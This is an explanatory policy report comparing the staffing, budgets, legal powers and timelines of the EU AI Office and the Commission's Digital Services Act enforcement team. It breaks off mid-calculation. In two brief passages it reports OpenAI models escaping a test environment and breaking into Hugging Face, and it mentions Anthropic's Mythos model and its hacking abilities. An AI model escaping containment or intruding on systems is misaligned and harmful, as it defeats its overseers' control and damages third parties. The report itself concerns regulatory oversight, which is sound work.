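# Will the EU AI Office repeat the capacity problems of Digital Services Act enforcement?

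## Two laws, two teams and one directorate-general

The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, directly supervises some of the world's largest technology firms under two laws. The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online platforms and search engines. The AI Act covers artificial intelligence, including general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and are built into many products. Both laws place extra duties on firms whose failures could harm whole societies, and both require those firms to identify the possible failures themselves, in writing. Commission staff then read these assessments and decide whether they are credible.

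Those staff all work in one department, the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CNECT). Its DSA enforcement team has supervised very large platforms since 2023. Critics say the team has too few people and too little technical knowledge to challenge what platforms write about themselves. DG CNECT's AI Office gained compulsory powers over the makers of AI models on 2 August 2026, and the worry is that it will have the same problems while supervising a harder technology.

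### Why the firm writes the first analysis

Under the DSA, a very large platform is an online platform or search engine that has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated as such. Article 34 of the adopted text, from the Council of the European Union, requires the provider to identify, analyse and assess the service's systemic risks at least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The provider must consider its recommender systems, content moderation, terms and conditions, advertising and data practices, and keep the supporting documents for three years in case the Commission requests them. Article 35 then requires the provider to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it found.

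Article 37 also requires the platform to pay for a yearly independent audit of its compliance. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is positive without comments, the platform has one month to set out what it will change or justify changing nothing. Article 42, in an unofficial online copy of the *Digital Services Act*, then requires the platform to send its risk report and audit to the Commission, and to publish versions without the confidential parts within three months of receiving the audit.

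The AI Act works similarly but relies less on outsiders. Its heaviest duties fall on providers of models with systemic risk, which are general-purpose models advanced enough to threaten large-scale harm. The law presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), a threshold now under review according to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. The main duties are in Article 55, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reprints as *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. Providers must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. They must also evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. Article 55 does not require providers to pay for a yearly audit or publish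 their risk analysis, so the AI Office can expect less free help from journalists and academics than the DSA enforcement team gets.

Most large providers meet these duties through the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but Meta had not signed as of May 2026, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). A firm that signs the safety chapter gives the AI Office a Model Report with its risk analysis and test results. Signing probably does not give a firm a formal presumption of conformity. The wording of *Article 55* reserves that presumption for firms that follow harmonised European standards, although some legal scholars extend it to the Code. Firms that follow neither the Code nor the standards must show the Commission that they comply by some other adequate means.

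Lawmakers probably chose this design because the firm has the usage data, the model and the engineers, and because they had no tested method to write into a statute. *Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work*, an academic article on the DSA, describes such assessments in content moderation as unknown territory for everyone involved, including regulators. The drawback is that the regulator starts from a document written by the firm it supervises. A missing risk is harder to spot than a wrong number, and the regulator needs its own people, data and time to spot it.

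### Two meanings of systemic risk

The DSA lists four kinds of systemic risk in Article 34 but has no single definition of the term. The four are the spread of illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to civic discourse, elections and public security; and harm relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being. A typical example is a recommender system that pushes false health claims to millions of people during a pandemic.

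The AI Act does define systemic risk, and more narrowly. Under Article 3(65), quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, the risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, rights or society. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, that is, into the products other firms build on the model. The standard example is a model that gives a would-be attacker much more help towards building a biological weapon than older models could.

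Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2026), think the Digital Services Act handles systemic risk better than the AI Act does. They read the AI Act as excluding any danger that older models pose about as much as new ones, however grave it is. They also note that the Code of Practice names four risks (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation) and leaves most fundamental rights concerns to a more general procedure. The Commission's August press release, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), is a little broader and lists threats to fundamental rights alongside those four.

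A narrow definition has advantages for a regulator short of people. Skilled testers can at least partly settle whether a model can help someone attack a computer network by trying to use it that way. It is harder to establish whether a recommender system has damaged an election campaign, because the question involves millions of users and the platform holds most of the evidence. The AI Office therefore has fewer risks to consider and can test for them more precisely, but it needs testers with scarce skills.

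The two regimes also overlap. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) records that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026, so OpenAI answers for the service under the DSA and for the underlying model under the AI Act. Recital 118 of the AI Act, which Hacker and colleagues discuss, presumes that a firm that has met its DSA duties has also met its AI Act duties for a model embedded in a very large platform, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. If the DSA team's review is weak, enforcement of both laws could therefore have the same gap.

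### What the Commission can do

The DSA's enforcement powers are in Articles 67 to 76. The AI Act's powers over model providers are fewer and are in Articles 91 (information), 92 (evaluations), 93 (measures) and 101 (fines).

| Power | DSA: very large platforms | AI Act: providers of general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Information requests | To the platform, its auditors and other firms that may know something (Art. 67) | To the provider, for its own documentation and anything else necessary to assess compliance (Art. 91) |
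| Access and inspection | Entry to premises, records and explanations of algorithms (Art. 69); access to databases and algorithms (Art. 72) | Access to the model, including source code (Art. 92); no power to enter premises |
| Evaluations | No separate power, though outside experts may assist with monitoring (Art. 72) | Tests of the model by the AI Office or by independent experts (Art. 92) |
| Binding commitments | Yes, if the platform offers them during proceedings (Art. 71) | Yes, if the provider of a model with systemic risk offers them during a "structured dialogue" (Art. 93) |
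| Corrective measures | Order to comply, plus an audited action plan for breaches of the special duties (Arts. 73, 75) | Compliance, mitigation, or restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model (Art. 93) |
| Maximum fine | 6% of worldwide annual turnover; 1% for failures over information or inspections (Art. 74) | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Art. 101) |

The AI Act's maximum fine is half the DSA's for breaches of the main duties, but higher for refusing to provide information or access. Christoph gives a lower limit of 1 percent or 7.5 million euros for such refusals, but Article 101 applies the 3 percent ceiling to them too. Under the DSA, the Commission can also impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover until a firm complies. Article 101 mentions periodic penalties but sets no rate for them.

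The AI Office has the more detailed rules on access to the technology itself. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which dates from July, lets the Commission ask for model weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves), for the infrastructure that hosts the model, and for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging so that the firm cannot watch the tests. In an emergency, it can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings.

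Under Article 93 of the AI Act, however, the Commission may require a provider to mitigate a systemic risk where an evaluation under Article 92 has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". On that wording, somebody has to test the model first. The DSA has no such step, so the Commission can find a platform in breach from documents and data and order it to fix the problem. Fines and orders to withdraw a model under the AI Act do not formally depend on an evaluation either. But a regulator would most often want a specific fix for a specific danger, and an AI Office that could not test models, or hire someone who could, would have trouble requiring one.

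### Two timelines

The DSA's duties began to apply to the first very large platforms in August 2023, and the Commission could enforce them immediately. It opened its first formal proceedings, against X, within months. Outsiders had to wait longer to read the platforms' first risk assessments and audits, which were published only towards the end of 2024, according to Scott (2025) in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*.

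Model providers had a gentler start, because for the first year the AI Office could talk to them but could not compel them to do anything. Their duties began on 2 August 2025, with special rules for models already on the market, as the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains. The Office's powers took effect on 2 August 2026, about three years after the first platform duties. The AI Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act adopted in 2026, postponed the separate rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems inside regulated products, but did not change the date for models.

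That year of grace gave the AI Office time to recruit and to see how providers document their models. It also means that in December 2026 the Office has been enforcing the rules for only four months, so there is very little record to judge it by. Most of the evidence has to come from the Office's resources and from how the DSA enforcement team fared with its own.

### Where the two teams sit

Both teams are part of DG CNECT, and neither is an independent agency. The AI Office is one of its directorates, and the DSA enforcement team works in another, the one for platforms. The Act defines the AI Office as a "function" of the Commission, as Marcelin (2026) notes in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. *Article 88* gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models and requires it to entrust the work to the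 AI Office, without limiting the Commission's freedom to organise itself. The Commission can therefore largely decide the size of each team, within its budget and staffing rules. For technical help, the DSA enforcement team can turn to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT), a group in the Commission's Joint Research Centre, and the AI Office can turn to a scientific panel of 60 independent experts.

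Besides supervising models, the AI Office draws up codes of practice and guidelines, works on innovation and the adoption of AI, and runs channels for complaints and whistleblowers. The AI Omnibus added to these tasks. Under the amended *Article 75*, the Office alone supervises many AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, as well as AI systems inside very large platforms. It is responsible for pre-market assessments of some high-risk systems, though outside bodies will carry them out on its behalf. It must also tell a national authority within four months whether it will act on a suspected infringement.

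The Office has tools for these systems that it lacks for models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a* provides for on-site inspections and the right to reclaim the full cost of supervision and enforcement from non-compliant operators. The new work will very likely pull some attention away from models, and Christoph expects it to compound the Office's shortage of resources. The AI safety unit, which handles the most advanced models, is one of several units, so a headcount for the whole AI Office is a poor guide to how many people read risk assessments.

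### What capacity means

From here on, capacity means what the Commission needs in order to use its powers: staff, money, expertise, access to evidence, and time. Staff are the people who work on supervision, not on policy or funding programmes. Money includes what a team can spend on outside contractors. Expertise is the ability to judge a firm's methods, whether the team has it in house or borrows it. Access to evidence is what a team obtains in practice, which may be much less than the law allows it to demand. Time is how long the team takes to get from a first question to a decision, relative to how fast the service or model changes.

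Money, staff expertise and speed can substitute for one another only up to a point. Money can pay for outside evaluators, but someone on the staff has to know what to ask them and how to judge their answers. Even an excellent test is of limited use if the provider has replaced the model before the results arrive.

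## Three views on whether the shortfall will recur

People who follow both laws disagree about which of these resources the AI Office lacks. Some expect it to have the DSA enforcement team's problems in a worse form, because it has few people, pays them far less than AI companies do and supervises products that change faster than it can close cases. The Commission thinks it has the technical staff and legal powers to avoid those problems. Others think enforcement depends less on staff numbers than on who takes the decisions and how the Commission works. Some hold more than one of these views. Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament, wants many more staff and also blames the Commission's working methods.

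### Why it could be worse this time

Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, compared the two teams most directly in a May 2026 article for Lawfare. He does not regard DSA enforcement as a failure. After its case against X, the Commission opened others against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None led to a fine in the first year, but he believes they persuaded platforms to stop treating compliance as a formality.

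Christoph worries that the AI Office is less well equipped than the DSA team, which had a larger staff and years of experience with EU competition law. Competition cases belong to another directorate-general, so much of that experience presumably came from colleagues and recruits. The unit that oversees models with systemic risk is small, and even fewer outsiders are qualified to test such models. He also cites the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. If critics are right that the better-equipped DSA team struggled to challenge what platforms wrote, the AI Office will probably struggle more.

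The AI safety unit had about 40 people when enforcement began. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported a staff of 36. This was days after news that OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, which would roughly double the unit if all 38 were new and joined it. But that figure is so close to the unit's existing size that it may include existing staff, and in late September the New York Times still counted only about 40 people there, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

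Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from autumn 2025, includes a complaint from Risto Uuk that the Office took so long to hire that candidates accepted other jobs. Uuk heads EU policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce risks from transformative technologies. The article also reports that the Office's job postings offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, lightly taxed, while technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million. Recruits must be EU citizens, and political pressure to balance nationalities shrinks the pool further. Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the Commission didn't announce an appointment until summer 2026.

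The DSA team recruits on the same pay scales as the AI Office, but it probably loses fewer lawyers and social scientists to seven-figure offers. Uuk also points to the UK's AI Security Institute, which employed around 250 people by August 2025 even though it had no comparable law to implement. He finds it hard to understand why the AI Office is so much less ambitious.

Voss has been making a similar complaint for two years. In *Getting serious about AI rules*, Voss (2024) called the Office "massively understaffed", with around 85 people, about 30 of them working on the Act itself, and asked for more than 200. The Office has since grown by about two thirds, to more than 140 people. Yet according to Uuk, Voss told a POLITICO podcast in autumn 2026 that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. Haberler's *AP'li Voss, AB Komisyonunun yapay zeka güvenlik risklerine yanıt veremediğini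 söyledi* (2026) carried similar criticism on 25 September. Voss is an ally and party colleague of the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, so he has little to gain from embarrassing her. His continued dissatisfaction suggests either that the Office grew far too little or that understaffing was only part of the problem.

The pace of change would be difficult even for a well-staffed regulator. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher who used to work at the AI company DeepMind, told Transformer that AI is newer and more fluid, and that its effects are harder to observe directly. He therefore thinks rule-makers need people who know in detail how firms train and deploy models.

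Bruegel's *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026) dates the DSA decision against X to December 2025, about two years after the Commission opened proceedings. If the AI Office opened a case now and took as long, it would finish around the end of 2028, and the provider would almost certainly have replaced the model by then. The decision would still be useful, because a provider that analysed one model's risks badly has probably used the same method on the next, and a ruling against the method would cover both. But it would come too late to prevent harm from the first model.

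### Why it need not recur

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, gave the official answer. After revelations about Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, the Polish MEP Piotr Müller asked how many officials worked on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on them. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Virkkunen replied that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI safety unit, and that most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The Office also gets support from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to which Anthropic has offered access to Mythos.

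This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes the staff are all lawyers. It is less reassuring about risks outside computing, since a cybersecurity specialist is well placed to judge whether a model can attack a network but not whether it can help someone make a pathogen. A technical background also does not show that someone has scrutinised an AI company's own tests, though some of the staff very likely have. Transformer lists among the unit's recruits Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the research organisation RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK's AI Security Institute. So the pay gap has not kept everyone away, though at least two people left the Office for the UK institute in 2025.

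Virkkunen also said that access to models would become compulsory in August 2026. The Office can therefore test some of a provider's claims directly, which is harder with a platform's claims about elections or public debate.

The European Commission also expects help from outside. Besides the scientific panel, the Office can turn to its new lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, whose career has focused on the safety, verification and control of AI-enabled systems. The Commission has also opened a dedicated channel through which firms that build products on someone else's model can report the model's provider. These firms use the models every day and have a commercial reason to notice problems, so their reports might partly make up for the absence of published risk assessments. But most of these arrangements were untested when enforcement began, and the panel had only recently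 held its first meeting.

The Office did at least start quickly. It made its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, which warns that they were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. In May, Christoph had picked out early requests as one of the choices to watch, because sending them routinely would show that the Office did not intend to wait for something to go wrong. On that test it has done reasonably well, although reading the answers and noticing what a provider left out is harder than sending the questions.

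The best argument for optimism is the history of the DSA enforcement team, which also began small, with a new law and no earlier cases to copy. By 2026 it was issuing decisions on platforms' risk assessments, such as the one against the online marketplace Temu. On this view, the early shortfalls were typical of a new regulator, and four months is too soon to judge the AI Office, just as the end of 2023 was too soon to judge the DSA team. The AI Office is also in the same directorate-general, so it can borrow procedures, and perhaps people, from colleagues who have already made the early mistakes.

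How reassuring this is depends partly on whether the two teams had similar starts, which Christoph disputes, and partly on how long the learning takes. The DSA team took two to three years to reach its first decisions on risk assessments, and recommender systems probably changed less in that time than AI models will in the next three years.

### Why staff numbers may not be the main limit

Extra staff are of little use if their superiors don't want to act on what they find. Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, argued in March 2026 that the EU should worry more about who enforces its digital rules. It said the Commission has become a political body with ambitions in trade, technology and defence, and so faces pressure in two directions. The United States has demanded concessions on digital regulation in return for relief from steel tariffs. Some in Europe want to use the rules to penalise foreign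 competitors. The Commission has given way to trade threats before. It suspended work on a digital levy in July 2021, and in 2024 it dropped sovereignty requirements from a planned certification scheme for cloud services.

Bruegel models the problem as a simple game. When the EU enforces its rules against American firms, it gains a benefit, B, and the United States suffers a smaller loss, L. A trade war would cost the EU D, which is larger than B. Without threats, the EU enforces and gains B. If Washington can credibly threaten tariffs in response to any enforcement, enforcing would leave the EU with B − D, which is negative, so the Commission does not enforce. But if an independent agency enforces regardless and the Commission cannot stop it, Washington can no longer avoid losing L. Tariffs would only add to its costs, so it should eventually give up on them.

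The conclusion depends on American threats being believable when the Commission is the enforcer but not when an agency is. A sceptic could easily reject that assumption, because a US government willing to hurt itself to make an example of the Commission might do the same to an agency. The EU would then get the trade war that the Commission had avoided.

The evidence for political distortion is also indirect. Bruegel acknowledges that nobody has yet shown the Commission to have enforced these laws wrongly. It adds that such proof would be hard to find because outsiders cannot see investigations that officials decide not to open. It therefore relies on research from other fields. One study of American banks found that regulators were 44.7 percent less likely to start enforcement action against banks that lobbied them. Another, on competition authorities in 30 OECD countries, found that formally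 independent authorities had a better reputation for the quality of their work. It also found that larger authorities did better work, which gives some support to the case for more staff as well as the case for independence.

Bruegel wants a separate agency for the DSA but not, for now, for the AI Act. It thinks the DSA attracts the most political pressure because of its links to free speech. The AI rules are also still changing, and the Commission needs its enforcers' expertise when it rewrites them. Since March, though, political pressure on the AI Act has become more visible. According to Uuk's summary, the New York Times reported in September that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation and that von der Leyen's commissioners had not decided whether to tighten regulation. Much of Bruegel's worry about the DSA therefore probably now applies to the AI Office too.

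Lena-Maria Böswald, a senior policy researcher at the think tank interface, is more concerned about the gap between the two teams' responsibilities, and gives ChatGPT as an example. Tech Policy Press' *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* puts its search users in the EU at 159.1 million, far above the DSA threshold, but notes that most people use ChatGPT through a chat interface that does not necessarily search the web. It is unclear whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately.

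Böswald, whose analysis Uuk also summarises, would use the DSA as the main law for risks from ChatGPT's design and use, such as those to elections and minors, and the AI Act for the model itself. She thinks a provider's documents under the AI Act can inform a platform's DSA risk assessment but cannot replace it. She sees the main remaining gap as institutional and wants the two teams to connect their risk assessments.

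In its document for the team that oversees the model, OpenAI could attribute a danger to how people use the service, and in its document for the team that oversees the service, it could attribute the same danger to the model. Each team might reasonably conclude that the other was responsible for dealing with it. Doubling the staff of both teams would not prevent this unless someone compared the two documents.

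Voss told POLITICO that the Commission's working methods do not suit developments that move this fast. His complaint is vague, but the hiring record partly supports it. Months-long recruitment and an unwritten wish to balance 27 nationalities are working methods that have helped keep the AI safety unit small. People who want more staff and people who want different working methods may therefore be asking for much the same reform.

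More capacity would not prevent every enforcement failure. The AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so the New York Times concluded that it was unclear whether the Act could be enforced over the Hugging Face break-in. The Office's powers had not yet begun in July, but even if they had, a unit four times the size would have faced the same legal doubt.

### Where the views part

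Five questions separate these views:

1. Does the AI Office have fewer people than the DSA enforcement team relative to its workload? Christoph's argument depends on this. A plain headcount cannot settle it, because the two teams supervise different numbers of firms and much of the AI Office does other work.
2. Do the staff, with whatever help they can borrow, have the expertise to challenge a firm's technical analysis? Virkkunen can point to the safety unit's technical backgrounds, and Uuk to the candidates who took other jobs while they waited.
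3. Has the DSA team learned to contest what platforms write about their own risks? If it has, a small start matters less and the AI Office has a method to copy. If its decisions so far involve only the easiest cases, the optimists lose their best argument.
4. Are AI models easier or harder to check than platforms? A regulator can run its own tests on a model, but a test that finds no danger may only mean that the testers did not look hard enough, and the next version may behave differently.
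5. Would a different organisation help? Bruegel would change who enforces the DSA, while Böswald would bring the two existing teams closer together. Anyone who shares Christoph's view could reply that two understaffed teams do not become well staffed by talking to each other.

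## Staff, money and workload compared

The DSA enforcement team is bigger than its counterpart in the AI Office and has more secure funding. The size of the gap depends on who is counted, because published figures for the AI Office range from 36 people to more than 140. In 2025 the DSA team had funds for dozens of people it had not yet managed to hire, so money has not been its main problem lately. The AI Office also seems to have fallen behind its recruitment plans.

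### The DSA team's empty posts

According to Kroet's *EU Commission ramping up digital platform enforcement*, the DSA team had about 81 staff in 2024, hired 51 people that year and had reached 127 by April 2025. The Commission wanted 200 by the end of 2025. It admitted that recruitment in 2024 had taken longer than expected, leaving it with fewer staff over the year than forecast.

The same thing happened in 2025. According to its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), the European Commission recruited 80 people for DSA work that year, including lawyers, policy officers, data scientists and project managers. Of these, 54 joined DG CNECT and 26 went to the Commission's offices in member states. Even if all 80 had arrived after April and nobody had left, the total would have been 207, so the team probably ended the year short of 200.

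Many of the recruits also came too late to do much in 2025. The Commission measures the year's work in full-time equivalents (FTEs), each equal to one person working full-time for a year. The DSA team put about 138 FTEs into supervision: 34 officials or temporary agents, 92 contract agents and 12 seconded national experts, whom national governments lend to the Commission. Contract agents, two thirds of the total, usually have fixed-term contracts and earn less than permanent officials, so some may well leave before a long case ends.

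The accounts for 2025 show how far the team fell short of its plans:

| DSA supervision, 2025 | Forecast (€ million) | Spent (€ million) | Unspent (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 29.2 | 21.2 | 8.1 |
| Operations and administration | 29.0 | 21.4 | 7.6 |
| Total | 58.2 | 42.6 | 15.7 |

The Commission attributes the gap in staff costs to late recruitment. An FTE cost it about 153,000 euros on average, so the unspent 8.1 million euros would have paid for just over 50 more, bringing the team from 138 FTEs to about 190. The platforms had already paid for these additional staff through their supervisory fees. The most useful lesson for the AI Office is that a regulator can secure funding for staff and still fail to get them in place.

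The target has since gone up. The European Commission's *Overview of elements accounted for the estimation of the amount* (2025) puts the need for 2026 at 270 FTEs, almost twice what the team had in 2025. The 2026 *Overview* gives the same figure for 2027. For both years the Commission budgeted for fewer than 270 because it expected some recruits to work only part of the year. If the mix of staff stays as it was in 2025, the money covers about 217 FTEs in 2026 and 246 in 2027.

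The operating budget matters too, since a team short of staff can buy some help. About half of the 21.4 million euros spent in 2025 went on IT, including databases, developers and forensic equipment. Another 5 million went to the EU's intellectual property office for expertise on infringements such as counterfeits. ECAT received 1 million for technical support. Nine contracts on subjects such as recommender systems, financial scams and the protection of minors cost 3.5 million. Excluding intellectual property, the team spent at most 4.5 million euros on outside analysis of platforms' risks, or less than 200,000 euros for each designated service. That is very little for checking a company like Meta or TikTok, although the team's own data scientists also do some of this work.

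### Making sense of the AI Office's numbers

Most of the published figures for the AI Office are probably right, but they count different groups of people. The largest figure covers the whole Office. Transformer reported more than 125 staff in autumn 2025 and a plan to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, which would have made about 160. In June 2026, Virkkunen still gave the total as "more than 140" in an answer to the European Parliament, reported by Pisonero Hernández. Half a year after its deadline, the Office had probably grown by only about half as much as planned. Either recruitment was slow or people were leaving, and quite possibly both.

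The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units, but only the Regulation and Compliance unit and the AI safety unit have enforcement as their main job. The other four deal with research excellence and robotics, innovation and policy coordination, AI for societal good, and health and life sciences, and do not supervise anyone. According to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, the two enforcement units together had 71 people when enforcement began, about half of the Office's staff.

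Staff figures for the AI safety unit alone have ranged since June 2026 from 36, reported by Stan, to just over 40. The lower number could reflect a few departures or a different way of counting agency staff and secondees. The latest figure is about 40, which leaves roughly 30 in the Regulation and Compliance unit.

The 38 extra people announced in July 2026 match the number of new staff listed in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the original draft of the AI Omnibus, as needed for the tasks that the amendment would add. Politis reported about 40 posts for the two enforcement units, becoming available during 2027. Both figures very likely refer to the same posts. If so, the posts are new, not all of them will go to the AI safety unit, and their main purpose is to supervise AI systems (the finished products), while that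 unit mainly works on the underlying models. Once the Commission has filled them, the two units should have about 110 people.

The main figures for the two teams are these:

| Figure | Date | Whom it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 127 people | April 2025 | Everyone working on the DSA | Kroet |
| 138 FTEs | Whole of 2025 | Time spent on DSA supervision | European Commission |
| More than 140 people | June 2026 | The whole AI Office | Pisonero Hernández |
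| 71 people | About 1 August 2026 | The AI Office's two enforcement units | Politis |
| About 40 people | Late September 2026 | The AI safety unit | Uuk |

The AI Office and the DSA team are not the same size, although their staff figures, "more than 140" and 138, are close. The AI Office figure includes people who fund robotics research and promote AI in hospitals, while the DSA figure leaves out some DSA work, such as general policy guidance and support for cases against smaller platforms. The Commission spent another 3 million euros on staff for those DSA tasks, enough for about 20 FTEs.

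A growing team's year-end headcount is also higher than its FTE total for the year. Somebody who starts on 1 October adds one person to the year-end headcount but only a quarter of an FTE to the year's total. The DSA team therefore had more than 138 people by December 2025. The AI Office reports headcounts, and it has not published how much of their time its 71 enforcement staff spend on models. They must spend some of it on other work, so comparing 71 people with the DSA team's 138 FTEs makes the AI Office look somewhat better staffed than it is.

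The two teams look more alike when compared at the same age. The DSA team had about 81 staff in 2024, its first full year of enforcement, and the AI Office began with 71. Christoph is right that today's DSA team is larger, but it has grown since then. The AI Office's enforcement side has been growing too. If the 30 or so people whom Voss counted as working on the Act in 2024 did roughly the same jobs as today's enforcement staff, it has more than doubled in two years.

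### Who pays for supervision

Under Article 43 of the DSA, the Commission charges the platforms a yearly fee to cover the estimated cost of supervising them, and it can spend the proceeds only on that supervision. It charged 54.8 million euros in 2025 for work in 2026. Unspent money lowers a later fee, so the 15.7 million euros left over from 2025 will reduce the fee for 2027 from 58.5 million to 42.9 million.

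AI companies pay no equivalent fee, and the AI Office depends on the general EU budget. The money for the 38 new posts comes from the Digital Europe Programme, which funds digital technology. For 2027, the European Commission planned to take it from the part of the programme that supports artificial intelligence, so each new supervisor would leave a little less money for promoting the technology. The Commission justified this by saying that the amendments would help with "accelerating AI development and deployment in Europe", which is an odd reason for hiring enforcement staff. The EU's current long-term budget ends in 2027, so any plan for 2030 depends on negotiations over the next one.

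The AI Office's total budget is less clear. Transformer, citing the think tank Center for Future Generations, puts it at 46.5 million euros. Transformer compares this with the 100 million pounds with which the UK's AI Security Institute began, so it is probably a starting budget for the whole Office, perhaps spread over several years. The figure happens to be close to the 46.1 million euros the Commission spent on all DSA work in 2025, but this does not show that the two enforcement teams have similar resources.

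### How many people per firm

At the end of 2025 the DSA team had about 5.8 FTEs for each of the 24 designated services it was responsible for. Google owns five of these services and Meta then owned two, so the team was dealing with at most 19 firms and had at least about 7.3 FTEs for each. The per-firm figure is the better comparison with the AI Office, because the office supervises model providers.

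The AI Office's figure is less certain because there does not seem to be a public count of the providers of models with systemic risk. By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed the Code of Practice, but many of them probably make only smaller models. Forkast, a trade outlet, reports that the Office sent its first information requests to over 30 providers, but that number covers general-purpose models of every kind, and no other source confirms it. A more cautious count starts with seven obvious candidates: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral AI, OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek, which McNeil lists among the firms the Office will monitor. The true number is probably higher.

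| Providers of models with systemic risk | People per provider, AI safety unit (40) | People per provider, both enforcement units (71) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5.7 | 10.1 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 7.1 |
| 15 | 2.7 | 4.7 |

If there are ten such providers and everybody in both units works on them, the AI Office has about as many people per firm as the DSA team had in 2025. But the staff of the Regulation and Compliance unit have much other work, including the rest of the AI Act. The AI safety unit alone would match the DSA team's staffing per firm only if there were five or six providers, and there are almost certainly more. The realistic ratio lies between the two columns, and the AI Office probably has fewer people per firm than the DSA team had.

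The gap isn't enormous, though, and the DSA team's FTEs include people who run IT systems, collect the fees and act as secretariat for the board of national regulators. Critics who compare 40 people with the whole DSA team are comparing a specialist unit with an entire enforcement operation.

The gap should widen if the Commission meets its targets. WhatsApp and ChatGPT joined the list of designated services in 2026, bringing it to 26 if the Commission has not removed any. A DSA team of 270 FTEs would have more than ten per service. Nobody has announced a comparable increase for supervising AI models.

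Even with equal staff numbers, the two teams would have different workloads. A platform has to submit one main risk assessment a year, while an AI provider prepares a Model Report for each new model, and the biggest developers release several models a year. The AI Office has fewer kinds of risk to consider, but it has to consider them more often and on a timetable that depends on when companies release their models. During 2025, the DSA team sent platforms more than 80 requests for information, issued seven sets of preliminary findings and adopted one non-compliance decision. If that took 138 FTEs for services that change fairly gradually, a team half the size will have to choose its cases carefully.

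### What critics want, and what it would cost

Pour Demain wants at least 160 supervisors by 2030, and eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked for the same number in an open letter, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). This target covers only supervisors, whereas the whole AI Office was supposed to have 160 people by the end of 2025. Even with 160 people, the Office would have had only about half as many supervisors as the think tanks want, assuming that its two enforcement units kept their share of about half the staff.

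Voss wants more staff, and sooner. In 2024 he asked for at least 200 people in the compliance and safety units alone, so his figure should be compared with the 71 people in those units, not the Office's 140. The units have about a third of the staff he asked for, and the posts planned for 2027 would bring them to just over half.

AI Founders, a Czech website, argues that with 36 officials, enforcement will be selective and driven by complaints. That is a reasonable prediction for the thousands of firms that use AI in their products, though national authorities supervise most of them. It is less convincing for the most advanced models, because forty people can read every report from ten providers. They would struggle to test each model thoroughly, however, and the case for 160 people depends on whether the AI Office should do that testing itself.

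Neither target requires extraordinarily fast hiring. To grow from 71 people to 160 in four years, the Office would need a net gain of about 22 a year. Starting from the AI safety unit's 40, it would need about 30 a year. The DSA team recruited 51 people in 2024 and 80 in 2025, so the Commission can hire at that speed, although AI specialists are harder to attract than lawyers or policy officers.

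The cost of 160 people is fairly easy to estimate from the DSA team's figures. For 2027, the European Commission puts the full annual cost of an official or temporary agent at 249,969 euros, of a contract agent at 135,293 euros and of a seconded national expert at 139,158 euros. These amounts include buildings, IT and social contributions. At the DSA team's 2025 mix of staff, the average is:

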